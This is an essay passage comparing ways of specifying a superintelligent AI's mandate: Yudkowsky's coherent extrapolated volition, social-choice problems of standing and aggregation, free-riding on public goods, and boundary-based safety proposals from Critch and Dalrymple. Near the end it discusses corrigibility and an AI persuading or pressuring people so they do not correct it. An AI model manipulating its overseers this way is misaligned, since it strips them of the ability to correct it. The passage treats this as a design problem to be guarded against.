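A mild, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if a muddled preference counted a tenth as much as a clear one, the smaller group would win by 10 to 6. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop, rather than guess, and let everyone see that it had failed.

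### Forbidding and requiring

CEV would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because choosing one of a thousand possible futures rules out the other 999, far more than a single prohibition does. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" In one of his examples, the AI extrapolates us so far that our future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand today. The AI should not make us fill our lives with cheesecake because of this, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

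A boundary-only guardian also mostly forbids things, but it would let people destroy their own cheesecakes. CEV could forbid an act that crosses nobody's boundary if enough people would come to regret it.

Whether a request counts as a "yes" or a "no" also depends on how someone words it. The river people in the valley could ask the AI to say no to barges, and the traders could ask it to say no to interference with shipping. Whichever side gets to phrase its wish as a prohibition needs less support, so this rule has a version of the baseline problem that Raz found in neutrality.

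Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules before he finished the paper. If every change required a compromise, people might never agree enough to replace a bad method the programmers had started with. He decided that the rules about agreement belonged mainly to the kind of world CEV might create, and should be part of the starting procedure only if they did not make the procedure too hard to change.

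### Background rules and direct help

Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would want CEV to set a few universal background rules that work like laws of nature, rather than manage people's lives. One such rule today is that people age, weaken and die, and he would like the AI to change it. He thinks the rules should be few enough for people to learn and regular enough to plan around. He guesses that the AI would give civilization "emergency first aid" and leave people to decide their own future.

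This sounds fairly close to the Sysop, but he would not program it in, because every such rule is a guess about what people want, adds another chance of error and may be hard to remove later. In the later essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still pictures a good superintelligence as one that sets up better rules and fades into the background, and says he is barred from writing this into the AI.

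### Leaving the result open

CEV's claim to neutrality therefore differs from the one made for boundaries. A boundary-only mandate fixes the rules and lets people live as they like within them, while CEV fixes only a procedure for choosing rules. An AI following that procedure could set up a boundary-only guardian, decide against one, or shut itself down on finding that humanity wants no such AI. Yudkowsky accepts that he might turn out to be among the 5 percent whose philosophy leads to pure libertarianism, in which case he would have thrown away the chance to give people that freedom.

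He defends the procedure by imagining that members of al-Qaeda are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew in their position. They can't just tell him to follow the Quran, because he would ignore them. The best advice he might accept is to distrust his present opinions, include everyone in the world and extrapolate what they would all want. The American would give them the same advice. This is a better argument from agreement than a peace treaty, because neither side accepts the procedure under threat.

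Extrapolated volition works only for people who think that learning and reflection bring them closer to the truth. A religious believer may hold that God's law binds people whatever they would want after further thought, and that clever people are especially good at reasoning their way out of it. Yudkowsky replies that the extrapolation will find any moral argument that would convince every open-minded person, but that doesn't help if people learn the truth by faith or revelation rather than through argument.

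In the monastery case, a boundary-only guardian would end the compulsory levy without considering whether the monks' religion is true. CEV might keep the levy if the seventy unwilling households' opposition is muddled, so that they resent paying but would also be upset to see the monastery close. It might also predict that everybody, including the monks, would lose their faith if they knew more. The monks would then have no voice in the result that they would recognize as their own. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises a similar doubt by contrasting a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders what happens to patterns in a mathematical game. If enough education would turn the first man into the second, it isn't clear that his new interests show what he wanted all along.

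### Who counts and how to count them

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that society has no single view for an AI to discover. Designers must first decide whose views count (standing), how the AI finds out what those views are (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation). The result can depend heavily on these decisions. Suppose, for example, that 100 adults are choosing between a guardian that only enforces boundaries and one that also treats the sick.

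| How the designers count | For boundaries only | For treating the sick too |
|---|---|---|
| Each adult has one vote | 55 | 45 |
| Standing: 20 children also vote, and all want treatment | 55 | 65 |
| Measurement: the AI uses informed views, and 10 adults change sides | 45 | 55 |
| Aggregation: people who want treatment care three times as much, and strength counts | 55 | 135 |

The boundary-only guardian wins in the first row and loses in the others, though nobody's values differ between the first row and the last.

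Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs some way of counting people's views before it can ask them how to count. He compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and other countries came about when men voted for it. Similarly, Yudkowsky would start with the billions of humans alive and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so chimpanzees would have no say in a decision that affects their future. Baum is especially worried about future generations, who could vastly outnumber the living and might get little consideration from an AI that counted only the views of people alive now.

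Yudkowsky had admitted part of this in 2004, when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He hoped that different reasonable starting points would lead to the same result, or at least to good results. This is possible, but nobody has shown it, and the example above gives some reason for doubt. Designers may also make such decisions without noticing. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), find that value alignment tends to deal with people's disagreements by combining their views, often only implicitly.

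An extrapolating AI also gives people a reason to influence its inputs before it starts. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could manipulate society's values to bias the AI. CEV might correct for propaganda, because it is based on what people would want if they knew more, but it could not restore the views of people whom the designers had been persuaded to leave out.

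### The same questions about boundaries

Baum says that ethical views chosen in advance face similar problems, and a boundary-only mandate is such a view. Its designers have to decide whether infants, animals, islands and AIs have boundaries. They also give themselves special standing. If five engineers write the mandate, Baum's definition of standing implies that only their values have been counted, even if the guardian protects billions of people.

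Measurement is easier because the guardian has to determine who owns what and who agreed to what, not what anyone would want after fifty years of reflection. Still, a man with dementia may refuse an operation he agreed to last year, and the guardian has to determine which answer counts. The river people may have no written deeds, only songs about where their grandparents fished.

The guardian seldom needs to combine people's views when a thing has one owner. But if a hundred people own a river together, the guardian needs a rule for deciding whether barges may use it. A unanimity rule lets one owner stop the barges, while majority rule lets 51 owners impose them on the other 49. Many small harms raise the same question. Baum's main example is a self-driving car. In one study, energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on the car's programming. A car that learns only from its passengers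 may drive fast and pollute more. A guardian avoids that result only if its designers have classed exhaust as crossing other people's boundaries and decided how much to allow.

### Arguing with the guardian

A large practical advantage of boundaries is that people can challenge the guardian's mistakes. If the guardian stops a trader's barge, the trader can ask whose river it is and produce a contract to show that the guardian was wrong. Other people can check the evidence and complain if the guardian treats the trader's rivals differently. Writing the rules is hard, as Nozick's unfinished cases show, but people can at least read them before the guardian is switched on.

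A trader stopped by CEV would have to dispute a prediction about what humanity would want under conditions that have never existed. He might not learn the reasons for the decision. Yudkowsky suspects that it would harm people if the AI argued with them or showed its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies instead of asking it for answers. Withholding the reasoning may help people do that, but it would leave the trader with no way to appeal.

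Berlin's warning about rulers who claim to serve people's "real" selves applies here too. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger in humans and says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks an AI could go further because it could predict people better and would lack the human urge to run other people's lives. His argument requires both claims to be true, and Fred could not easily check either.

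Yudkowsky does suggest one check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. But the judge might veto progress as well as disaster. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the year 2000. Even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who was horrified by the future could not be sure whether he or the AI was mistaken.

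The judge matters because CEV guarantees no fixed rights. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80 percent of people would remain selfish after extrapolation. They might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, which the Sysop would have prevented. They might also exclude the other 20 percent from later decisions.

Fixed rules can fail too. In the discussion of *The Elysium Proposal*, a plan that combines extrapolated volition with protective rules, a critic imagines a clever AI that wants to hurt a man named Steve. Only rules written by humans protect him, and the AI will think of ways around them that no human could understand. The critic sees a deeper problem in Steve having had no say in which preferences about him the AI adopted. A boundary-only guardian would have no wish to hurt Steve, but his enemies might have clever AIs of their own, and the guardian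 would have to allow any cruelty its rules did not forbid.

### Correcting a mistaken rule

The best reason to prefer CEV is that people are often wrong about rights. If someone had switched on a boundary-only guardian in the United States in 1800, with ownership defined by the law of the time, it would have caught people who escaped from slavery and returned them to their owners. A libertarian today would say that the guardian had the boundaries wrong because the enslaved people owned themselves. But many of the people who could have written its rules in 1800 did not believe that, and a guardian with no instruction to reconsider would still be enforcing their opinion.

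An AI following CEV would have tried to work out what everyone, including the enslaved, would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. The answer would probably have been to end slavery, though this would have been less likely if the designers had counted only citizens' wishes. Yudkowsky expects later generations to find some of our normal practices just as shocking. He thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

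CEV could also make a mistake permanent. Yudkowsky guesses that its first act might be to adopt a bill of rights that binds every later system forever, even if people change their minds. After that decision, CEV could no longer correct errors.

Designers could try a simpler way to make boundaries correctable, such as letting three quarters of all adults amend the rules in a public vote. Real people would cast the votes and could check the count, so nobody would have to trust an extrapolation. But they would vote with the knowledge and prejudices of their time, and a vote in 1800 might not have freed any slaves. The designers would also have to decide who could vote, and they would be allowing a large majority to redraw a minority's boundaries, which supporters of the mandate want a guardian to prevent.

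## Public goods that everyone wants and nobody buys alone

If three quarters of adults could amend a guardian's rules, a tax might be one of their first additions. A strict boundary-only mandate does not allow taxes, and without them people may never pay for some things that nearly all of them want.

Suppose a flood wall costs $1,000 and is worth $30 to each of 100 households. If every household pays $10, each comes out $20 ahead. But the builders will make the wall 1 percent lower for each $10 they don't receive, so a household that keeps its $10 loses only about 30 cents' worth of protection, however many others pay. Economists call it free-riding when people let others pay for something they will enjoy anyway. If all 100 households do it, no wall is built, and each saves $10 but goes without protection worth $30.

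*Public goods and government action* (Anomaly, 2015) quotes David Hume's 1739 description of the problem. Two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the job will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbors can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Hume's solution was government. Anomaly thinks nearly all plausible political theories let governments provide at least some public goods.

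A government would make all 100 households pay for the wall. A strict boundary-only guardian would treat that tax as a boundary crossing, because the $10 belongs to the household, which has not agreed to hand it over. The tax would still be a crossing even though the household ends up $20 better off, just as a burglar who leaves behind something more valuable than he took has still broken in. The tax would be legitimate only if every household had agreed to it beforehand, or if the initial allocation had never given them full ownership of the money.

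### A thousand nobles and a million peasants

People also want some things for moral reasons and not for personal benefit, such as an end to poverty in a country they will never visit. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls these "moral public goods". Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses his term and credits the economist Milton Friedman with noticing the problem first.

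Christiano illustrated the problem in 2020 with a kingdom of 1,000 nobles, who each earn $10,000 a day, and a million peasants, who each earn $1. Welfare in the example depends on the logarithm of income, so doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, and a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. Each noble cares about all the peasants together as much as he cares about himself, so he cares about any one peasant a millionth as much.

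If a noble gives a dollar to the peasants, it does 10,000 times as much good as it would do him, but he gives that good only a millionth of the weight. The gift is therefore worth 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01, to him, compared with 1 for keeping the dollar, so he keeps it. But if a tax takes a dollar from each of the 1,000 nobles, the result is worth 1,000 × 0.01, or 10, to him, which is more than the dollar he loses. He would therefore vote for the tax, even though he would never give to the peasants on his own.

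Each additional dollar does less good as the peasants get richer. Christiano says the nobles would prefer a 90 percent income tax, with the proceeds divided equally, to no tax, though on his numbers they would only just prefer it. They would do best with a tax of about 45 percent, leaving each noble with about $5,500 a day and each peasant with about $5.50. Christiano thinks the argument supports taking about half of people's income, not 99 percent.

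A strict guardian would block even the 45 percent tax, although every noble and every peasant wants it. The nobles could try to sign a contract instead. But a noble who stayed out while the other 999 signed would keep an extra $4,500 a day, and each peasant would lose less than half a cent.

David Friedman, a libertarian economist, has argued that feeding the hungry doesn't require politicians, because if almost everyone favors it, some kind person will do it anyway. Christiano's kingdom is a counterexample, since everyone there favors feeding the hungry but nobody does it.

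One reader objected that Christiano had picked nobles who care just enough to support a tax but not enough to give. Real people vary, so if the average voter supports food stamps, the most generous quarter of the population could probably pay for them voluntarily. Christiano replied that people can support a tax while caring far less than they would need to before giving alone. A noble who cared a tenth as much about the peasants would be indifferent to the tax, and one who cared a hundred times as much would start giving on his own. These levels differ by a factor of 1,000 because 1,000 nobles share the cost of the tax. In a country with many millions of taxpayers, they would differ by a factor of more than a million.

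The same reader pointed out that caring about particular people can partly replace a tax. If each noble had 1,000 peasants of his own and cared about them as much as about himself, he would give them almost half his income without any state. But the nobles still wouldn't pay for a wall along the kingdom's border. Rich donors can also choose a project small enough to pay for alone, as Andrew Carnegie did with public libraries. The reader thought such donors compete for prestige more than for effectiveness.

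A second reader doubted that people see poverty this way. Governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer, so voters who saw poverty abroad as a shared problem would probably press for a binding treaty on aid. Instead, rich countries now give a smaller share of their income than they did in 1960. The reader also thought that Christiano's argument predicts larger shares from larger countries, where more taxpayers contribute together, but Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden are among the most generous. Christiano answered that international cooperation is weak on most subjects, so its weakness on aid is not much evidence. But he agreed that aid budgets are small mostly because people don't care very much. So although people could all want a tax and still give nothing, as in his example, low giving doesn't show that they want the tax.

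### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought applies Christiano's argument to a distant future in which a million people each own a galaxy. An owner can fill his galaxy with simulated copies of himself, which only he values, or with "consensium", Forethought's term for something that everyone values a little, such as a civilization of happy people. Each owner values a galaxy of his own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

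If the owners act separately, they all choose copies, and each gets a value of 1. If they all switch to consensium, each gets 1,000, because each of the million galaxies is worth a thousandth to him. But an owner who secretly keeps his copies while the others switch gets 1 from his copies and 999.999 from the others' consensium, so he does better by free-riding.

Forethought's second example has 10 billion people and $100 trillion, which is $10,000 each if they divide it equally. People spend money on basics such as food (*x*), on copies of themselves (*y*) and on consensium, of which the world has a total of *g*. Each person's satisfaction is

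√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

The square root means people care much more about their first dollars of basics than about later ones. Forethought compares three arrangements.

| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler owns everything | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| Everyone has an equal share and acts alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone has an equal share and they coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

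A person acting alone buys basics until another dollar of them would add less to his satisfaction than the 0.025 he gets from a dollar of copies, which happens at $400. He spends the other $9,600 on copies, because a dollar of consensium would add only five trillionths. If everyone coordinates, each dollar he gives up produces $10 billion of consensium, which adds 0.05 to his satisfaction, twice as much as a dollar of copies. He therefore buys no copies and stops buying basics at $100.

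Coordination raises each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505. But someone who kept his $10,000 while everybody else paid for consensium would reach about 755. This is why Forethought warns against "libertarian futures where individuals have total control of their own resources", and against worlds with millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute. It favors widespread power and governments that can tax people for shared goods they vote for.

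If a boundary-only guardian began by dividing space equally, people would start with the arrangement in the table's second row. They could move to the third row only if all or nearly all of them agreed, and each would have a reason to hold out.

The number of people also matters. In this example, each person values a dollar of copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium. With only 4 billion people, a coordinated dollar would add 0.02, less than a dollar of copies would, so nobody would want the tax. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are more plausible than a few billion, in which case much smaller groups could gain from coordinating.

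### Preferences that change the result

Forethought is very unsure what people will want after superintelligence, and its conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of preference. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does. When they learn that one charity does far more good per dollar than another, they rarely decide to give more in total. Someone who always gives 5 percent won't want to give 10 percent merely because everyone else will match it, so a tax of more than 5 percent would take money they wanted for themselves.

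Other people might want only a limited amount for themselves. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources, and each person wants one unit for private use before caring much about anything shared. A single ruler would keep one unit and spend 99 on shared goods. If 20 people owned the resources equally, they would keep 20 units and spend 80, so spreading out ownership would reduce the amount that goes to shared goods. Coordinating would make no difference unless they cared enough about the shared goods to give up part of their own units.

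For several kinds of preferences between these extremes, Forethought finds that a ruler spends less on shared goods than a large group that coordinates, but more than a large group that doesn't. The ruler eventually runs out of things he wants for himself, whereas people with small shares still have private wants to satisfy. Dividing property widely and then forbidding taxes could therefore be the worst of the three arrangements for shared goods. This isn't a good reason to prefer a ruler, since he might not share anyone else's idea of a good cause.

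Coordination also helps only if people share some moral aims but have other aims as well. Even then, the shared aims may be bad. Forethought mentions a future in which people pool their money to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, which would be worse than if they had all spent it on themselves.

### Contracts, clubs and reputations

Defenders of the guardian could say that people don't need a tax because the guardian will enforce any contract they sign. Anomaly distinguishes two reasons someone might refuse to pay for the wall. They may hope to enjoy it for free, or they may be willing to pay but fear that too few others will. A contract can assure the second kind of person that others will pay.

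The philosopher David Schmidtz proposed contracts that become binding only if enough people sign. If the wall contract needs 100 signatures, nobody can end up paying $10 toward a few useless feet of wall. The contract also removes the temptation to free-ride, because a household that refuses gets no wall. Anomaly thinks these contracts work reasonably well for local goods. Negotiating becomes expensive when more people are involved, and negotiators can't tell free riders from people who really don't want the good. Someone also has to enforce the contract, and the guardian could do that.

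Forethought argues that large contracts are fragile even when everyone would gain. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to sign, perhaps through stubbornness or a mistake, the chance that all of them sign is only about 37 percent. A contract that needs 90 percent of the signatures can still take effect if a few people refuse, but that gives people a reason to refuse.

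In one of Forethought's calculations, 1,000 people each value a dollar of the shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and receives at least $9 worth of value. But one person's signature changes whether the contract succeeds only if exactly 899 others sign. If fewer others sign, the contract fails anyway, and if more do, that person would have been better off not signing. When everyone decides separately and is equally likely to sign, each signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

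The contract is more likely to succeed when each person benefits more from the good. If 100 million people each value a dollar's worth of the good at a tenth of a cent, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they each value it at a thousandth of a cent, the contract almost never succeeds, even though each signer would get $900 worth of value for $1 if it did.

These figures depend on people signing at the same time without knowing what others have done. Suppose the 1,000 people sign publicly in a fixed order. The first 100 could refuse, and each of the other 900 would know that the contract needed their signature. This arrangement could work if everyone were rational, though the 900 might be too angry at the first 100 to sign. Forethought has spent less time on arrangements with several rounds and thinks one of them might succeed.

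It presents some other ideas as less promising. A contract could pay signers a small sum if it failed, but people free-ride mainly because they hope it will succeed without them. Someone could promise to match donations, but without taxes it isn't clear where the matching money would come from. The economists Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that no voluntary scheme within some classes of one-round arrangements can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good they can enjoy without paying.

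An ASI could make negotiation easy and predict who would accept a deal. Forethought initially expected this to solve the problem. But advanced technology might also let people change their own values. A woman who expects to be asked for money to protect wild animals could alter her mind to stop caring about them. The ASI would predict her refusal and leave her out of the contract, and other people would pay for the result she used to want. If everyone who cared did the same, nobody would be left to fund the protection.

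The ASI could commit to a deal that includes everyone who had ever cared about animals. If it committed first, someone who cares about animals would have no reason to change her values, because doing so would make the deal fail. If she changed them first, the commitment would come too late. Each side would therefore have a reason to act before the other, and Forethought suspects that this problem may have no solution. A guardian that only enforced contracts would not stop her from changing her values, since her mind is within her own boundary.

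Groups can also exclude people who don't pay. A tennis club can lock its gate, and a neighborhood might be able to keep free riders out of a playground. But nobody can stop people who gave nothing from being glad that poverty has ended. Where exclusion is impossible, concern for their reputation can lead people to give, but Forethought expects social pressure to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands. People can also use social pressure to support the wrong causes or punish others too severely, and no one is in charge of changing it.

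Another proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, relies on how people reason about their choices. If the universe contains huge numbers of beings who make decisions much as you do, your choice to give is evidence that they will give too, so you can't expect them to give while you free-ride. This would need no tax and cross no boundary, but it would persuade only people who accept an unusual theory of rational choice and believe that all those similar beings exist.

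### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can show how often people free-ride. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor lost 0.6. If all four students contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. If one contributed nothing and the other three contributed everything, the free rider earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

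Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, and the experimenters reshuffled others after every round. All the students also played ten rounds in which they could pay to punish one another. The first punishment point cost the punisher one token and took away 10 percent of the other student's earnings for that round. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

| Groups | Without punishment | With punishment |
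|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The students punished people they would never meet again, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the group's average. Purely selfish students would never have paid to punish a stranger, and with no punishment to fear, they would have contributed nothing in any of these conditions. In the first round, groups earned roughly 40 percent less with punishment than without it. By the last round, fixed groups earned about 20 percent more with punishment, and reshuffled groups about 10 percent more.

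Outside a laboratory, taking a tenth of a neighbor's earnings because he won't contribute is a fine. A boundary-only guardian would prevent it unless he had agreed to the rule, but it would let people tell him they disapproved. Later experimenters found that disapproval alone also raised contributions, though by less than fines did.

Expulsion looks more compatible with the mandate, since people may choose whom to work with. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman had 128 students play in groups of 16, each with $10 of play money per round. Each dollar put in the shared account paid every member 20 cents. Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67 percent of the students' money in the first round to 8 percent in the fifteenth.

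The same students then played a version in which half the members could vote someone out. Those who voted for a successful expulsion each paid 25 cents of play money. Contributions started at 83 percent and rose to about 98 percent by round 12. The groups expelled an average of 4.5 students out of 16, always the lowest or second-lowest contributors. Other students played with expulsion from the beginning and expelled fewer. Contributions fell sharply in the last round, when nobody could vote, as Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) report in the working paper of the same title.

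The expelled students went into a second group, where they received only $5 a round. A club that expels a member normally takes away only the club's benefits. Halving his income from elsewhere would amount to a fine, so the experiment may exaggerate how well a guardian's subjects could do with expulsion alone. Expulsion also doesn't work for goods such as national defense and clean air, as Cinyabuguma and colleagues note, because a country can't, for example, exclude one house from its army's protection.

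These experiments are good evidence that people care about more than money and that small groups can often make free-riders cooperate, but much weaker evidence about how ten billion people would behave. The students could see what each member of their group had contributed, and each got back 20 or 40 percent of what they put in. In Forethought's second example, a contributor gets back about a five-billionth of what he gives up. The students were also paying for something that benefited them, so the results don't show whether people would punish someone for giving too little to strangers abroad.

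A guardian could publish everyone's contributions, which would make a large society resemble a small group in one respect. But people might consider their bank records protected by their boundaries, and it would be hard for anyone to know or care about ten billion people.

### People who don't want the wall

Suppose two people have the same income under a boundary-only guardian. One wants a larger house and can buy it. The other wants to end poverty abroad, as millions of other people do, but her money alone will make almost no difference. The guardian refuses to let anyone collect the money her goal depends on, though it has not judged her goal less worthy than his. The mandate is therefore neutral in intent between private and shared goals, but in effect it favors private ones.

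Libertarians can reply that a tax isn't neutral either, because people have to pay for things they don't value. Anomaly notes that a public park is a nuisance to somebody with a pollen allergy, and that people at risk of being eaten by lions may not want them saved. Governments also tend to provide too many public goods, since politicians spend other people's money and like to reward their supporters. Forethought agrees that taxes force minorities to pay for goods they don't care about, but still thinks taxation is the best method available.

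The reply is weaker when everybody wants the good. Schmidtz thinks making people contribute is paternalistic even then, but benignly so. Anomaly disagrees. If each household wants the wall and knows that only a law will get it built, the law doesn't override anyone's judgment. A boundary-only guardian would still forbid the tax if one household refused, even if it only hoped to free-ride.

Now suppose that ten of the 100 households live on a hill that never floods. A $10 tax makes the other 90 better off by $20 each and these ten worse off by $10 each. A libertarian can say that the tax robs the ten to protect their neighbors' property, and that the overall gain of $1,700 doesn't excuse it. The town can easily solve this case by exempting the ten and charging the others $11.11 each, because anyone can see who lives on the hill.

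Moral public goods don't allow this solution, because nobody can see whether someone else cares about poverty abroad. Christiano would be happy to excuse people who are purely selfish, but if indifferent people were exempt, everyone would have a reason to claim indifference. A society therefore has to risk either taking money from people who don't want the good or losing the good because people who want it pretend not to. The boundary-only mandate rules out the first risk and allows the second, however large. Libertarians can defend that choice by arguing that taking someone's money is worse than failing to help, but people who care most about the poor have no reason to call it neutral.

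## Boundaries as an alternative to maximizing welfare

In 2022 a few AI researchers took up the idea of boundaries because they feared that a powerful AI might kill everyone. Nobody knew how to give an AI the whole of human values, so they looked for a short rule that would at least keep people alive. They also revived the claim to neutrality in a new form. Nozick had defended boundaries as rights, but these researchers hoped that boundaries were also part of the physical world, like the membrane around a cell, so that engineers could find them without first deciding what is good.

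### What utility theory leaves out

Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent by its utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) describes boundaries as a key concept missing from utility theory. Critch thinks game theory and bargaining theory also lack the concept, and that it might help explain how rational agents would deal with one another.

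Suppose Ann and Bob can earn $100 by working together and have to agree on how to divide it. According to a standard theory by the mathematician John Nash, they should choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. Each person's gain is what they get from the deal minus what they would have without it. If both would have nothing without a deal, each gets $50. But if Bob threatens to burn down Ann's $40 barn unless they agree, a deal also saves her the barn, so her gain is her share plus $40. They now maximize (*a* + 40) × *b*, where *a* is her share and *b* is his. This gives Ann $30 and Bob $70, which is $20 more than he would get without the threat.

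Their utility functions don't show whether such a threat should count. A rule about boundaries does, because it requires each to leave the other's property alone if they make no deal, which puts them back at $50 each. But the rule works only if they know who owns what. If Bob believes Ann's grandfather stole the land under the barn from Bob's grandfather, he will say he has the right to clear it.

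Critch uses "boundary" to mean an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists his examples, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network and a national border. He warns that not every constraint or social norm counts as a boundary. He avoids saying that humans "prefer" others to respect a boundary, because he wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.

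### A short list of prohibitions

David Dalrymple (known as davidad) wanted to use boundaries in a proposal for safe AI, published in December 2022. The proposal depends on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). A computer model predicts what would happen if an AI took a certain course of action, and people check the prediction against a list of features they can understand. Each feature scores zero if nothing has gone wrong and less than zero if something has. The hypothesis is that some such list meets two conditions.

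1. If every score stays close to zero, humanity will very probably survive.
2. Technology within our reach can very probably keep the scores there.

Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing. You don't need to understand music to know that a concert below 80 decibels is safe for the ears. He hopes to find a list that demands more than "don't kill everyone" but much less than everything humanity would endorse under CEV.

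The "MVP" in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that works. Dalrymple thinks survival doesn't require putting much ethics into the AI, and most items on his list would forbid boundary violations. The AI could therefore prevent deaths from pandemics, which cross a boundary, but probably not deaths from cancer, which does not.

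This division doesn't follow the size of the harm, since cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, far more than most epidemics. Some cancers begin with a virus caught from another person, so the AI might have to trace a tumor's history to classify it. A patient could invite the AI to operate, and accepting would cross no boundary, but a list of prohibitions gives the AI no reason to accept.

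Dalrymple accepts this because the list is only a first step. He wants to end the period in which AI might destroy humanity, and leave harder problems, such as how to build something like CEV, until afterwards. He would keep the AI contained and use its plans only if they do a limited job in a limited time and verifiably respect people's natural boundaries. The AI would not have to care about people at all. According to one account of the proposal, such a list might be safe enough for a few weeks but risky to rely on for decades. Cancer patients would lose little in a few weeks, but they could lose a great deal if whoever controlled the AI decided to keep the arrangement.

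### The worst-treated citizen

In August 2022 Dalrymple also described a longer-lasting guardian, a "night watchman Singleton" that would give its citizens, possibly including AIs, a basic level of security and do nothing else. He has said that his use of "night watchman" goes back to Nozick. Everyone could have their own AI, because the watchman would stop them from using it to wage war. The drawback, he wrote, is that a single failure of the watchman could be irrecoverable.

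This watchman would give each citizen a score of zero, or a negative score if somebody had violated their boundary or they lacked a basic share of natural resources. The watchman would try to raise the lowest score. Suppose one citizen scores −5 and a billion others score zero under one policy, while everyone scores −4 under another. The watchman would choose the second, and a billion people would suffer serious violations to spare one person something slightly worse.

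Nozick would probably have objected that this makes protecting rights a goal, as in the "utilitarianism of rights" he rejected, although Dalrymple's version is based on the worst case instead of the total. The rule about resources also goes beyond protecting boundaries. A man with no land or food would lower the watchman's score even if nobody had robbed him. To raise the score, the watchman would have to take something from other people or reserve a share for him from the start.

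### Can mathematics find the boundaries?

Dalrymple hopes to define boundaries with Markov blankets, a tool from statistics. If you know the exact state of a thing's Markov blanket, information about the outside doesn't help you predict the inside any better. For example, the weather affects the air in a closed tent only through the canvas. If you know exactly what is happening at the canvas, a weather report won't improve your predictions about the air inside, so the canvas is the tent's Markov blanket. A living thing's blanket includes the senses, through which the world affects it, and the muscles, through which it affects the world. Roughly, an AI violates the boundary if it bypasses the blanket, for instance by putting an electrode into someone's brain.

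In principle, a computer could search for Markov blankets without being told what matters, but it would find far too many. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* points to a mathematical result that such boundaries are ubiquitous in complex systems. A tumor is partly separate from the tissue around it, and a criminal gang is partly separate from the rest of its city. A guardian that protected every boundary it found would have to defend the tumor against the surgeon. Somebody therefore has to choose which systems the guardian should protect, because this can't be determined from the statistics alone.

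Boundaries can also be nested. Suppose a father locks his adult daughter in the house, and their country forbids its police to enter homes. The daughter, the household and the country all have boundaries, and a formula that detects all three doesn't determine which one should prevail. A guardian could always favor the innermost boundary, which would free the daughter. But her cells have boundaries too, so the same rule would have the guardian protect them from her surgeon, which nobody wants. Most liberals want the individual person to prevail over both cells and countries. That may be an excellent rule, but it comes from a moral view about persons that many people who put family or nation first do not hold.

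Persuasion is an even harder case. Critch applies boundaries to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He says a corrigible AI must respect a boundary around a person's ability to decide whether to correct it. It must not interfere "too much" with her perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that reduces her autonomy. But anything the AI tells her affects her thoughts. For the boundary to allow a warning about a gas leak but not a month of flattery, people have to define "too much" and "autonomy".

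D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that banning deception would not be enough. A highly persuasive AI could presumably change people's minds without lying. It could also pressure them, but pressure varies in kind and degree, and it is unclear how much of it is morally wrong. If a boundary-enforcing AI treated all persuasion as a boundary violation, it would have to stop every election campaign and sermon. If it allowed any honest argument, it would let a highly skilled persuader talk people out of their savings.

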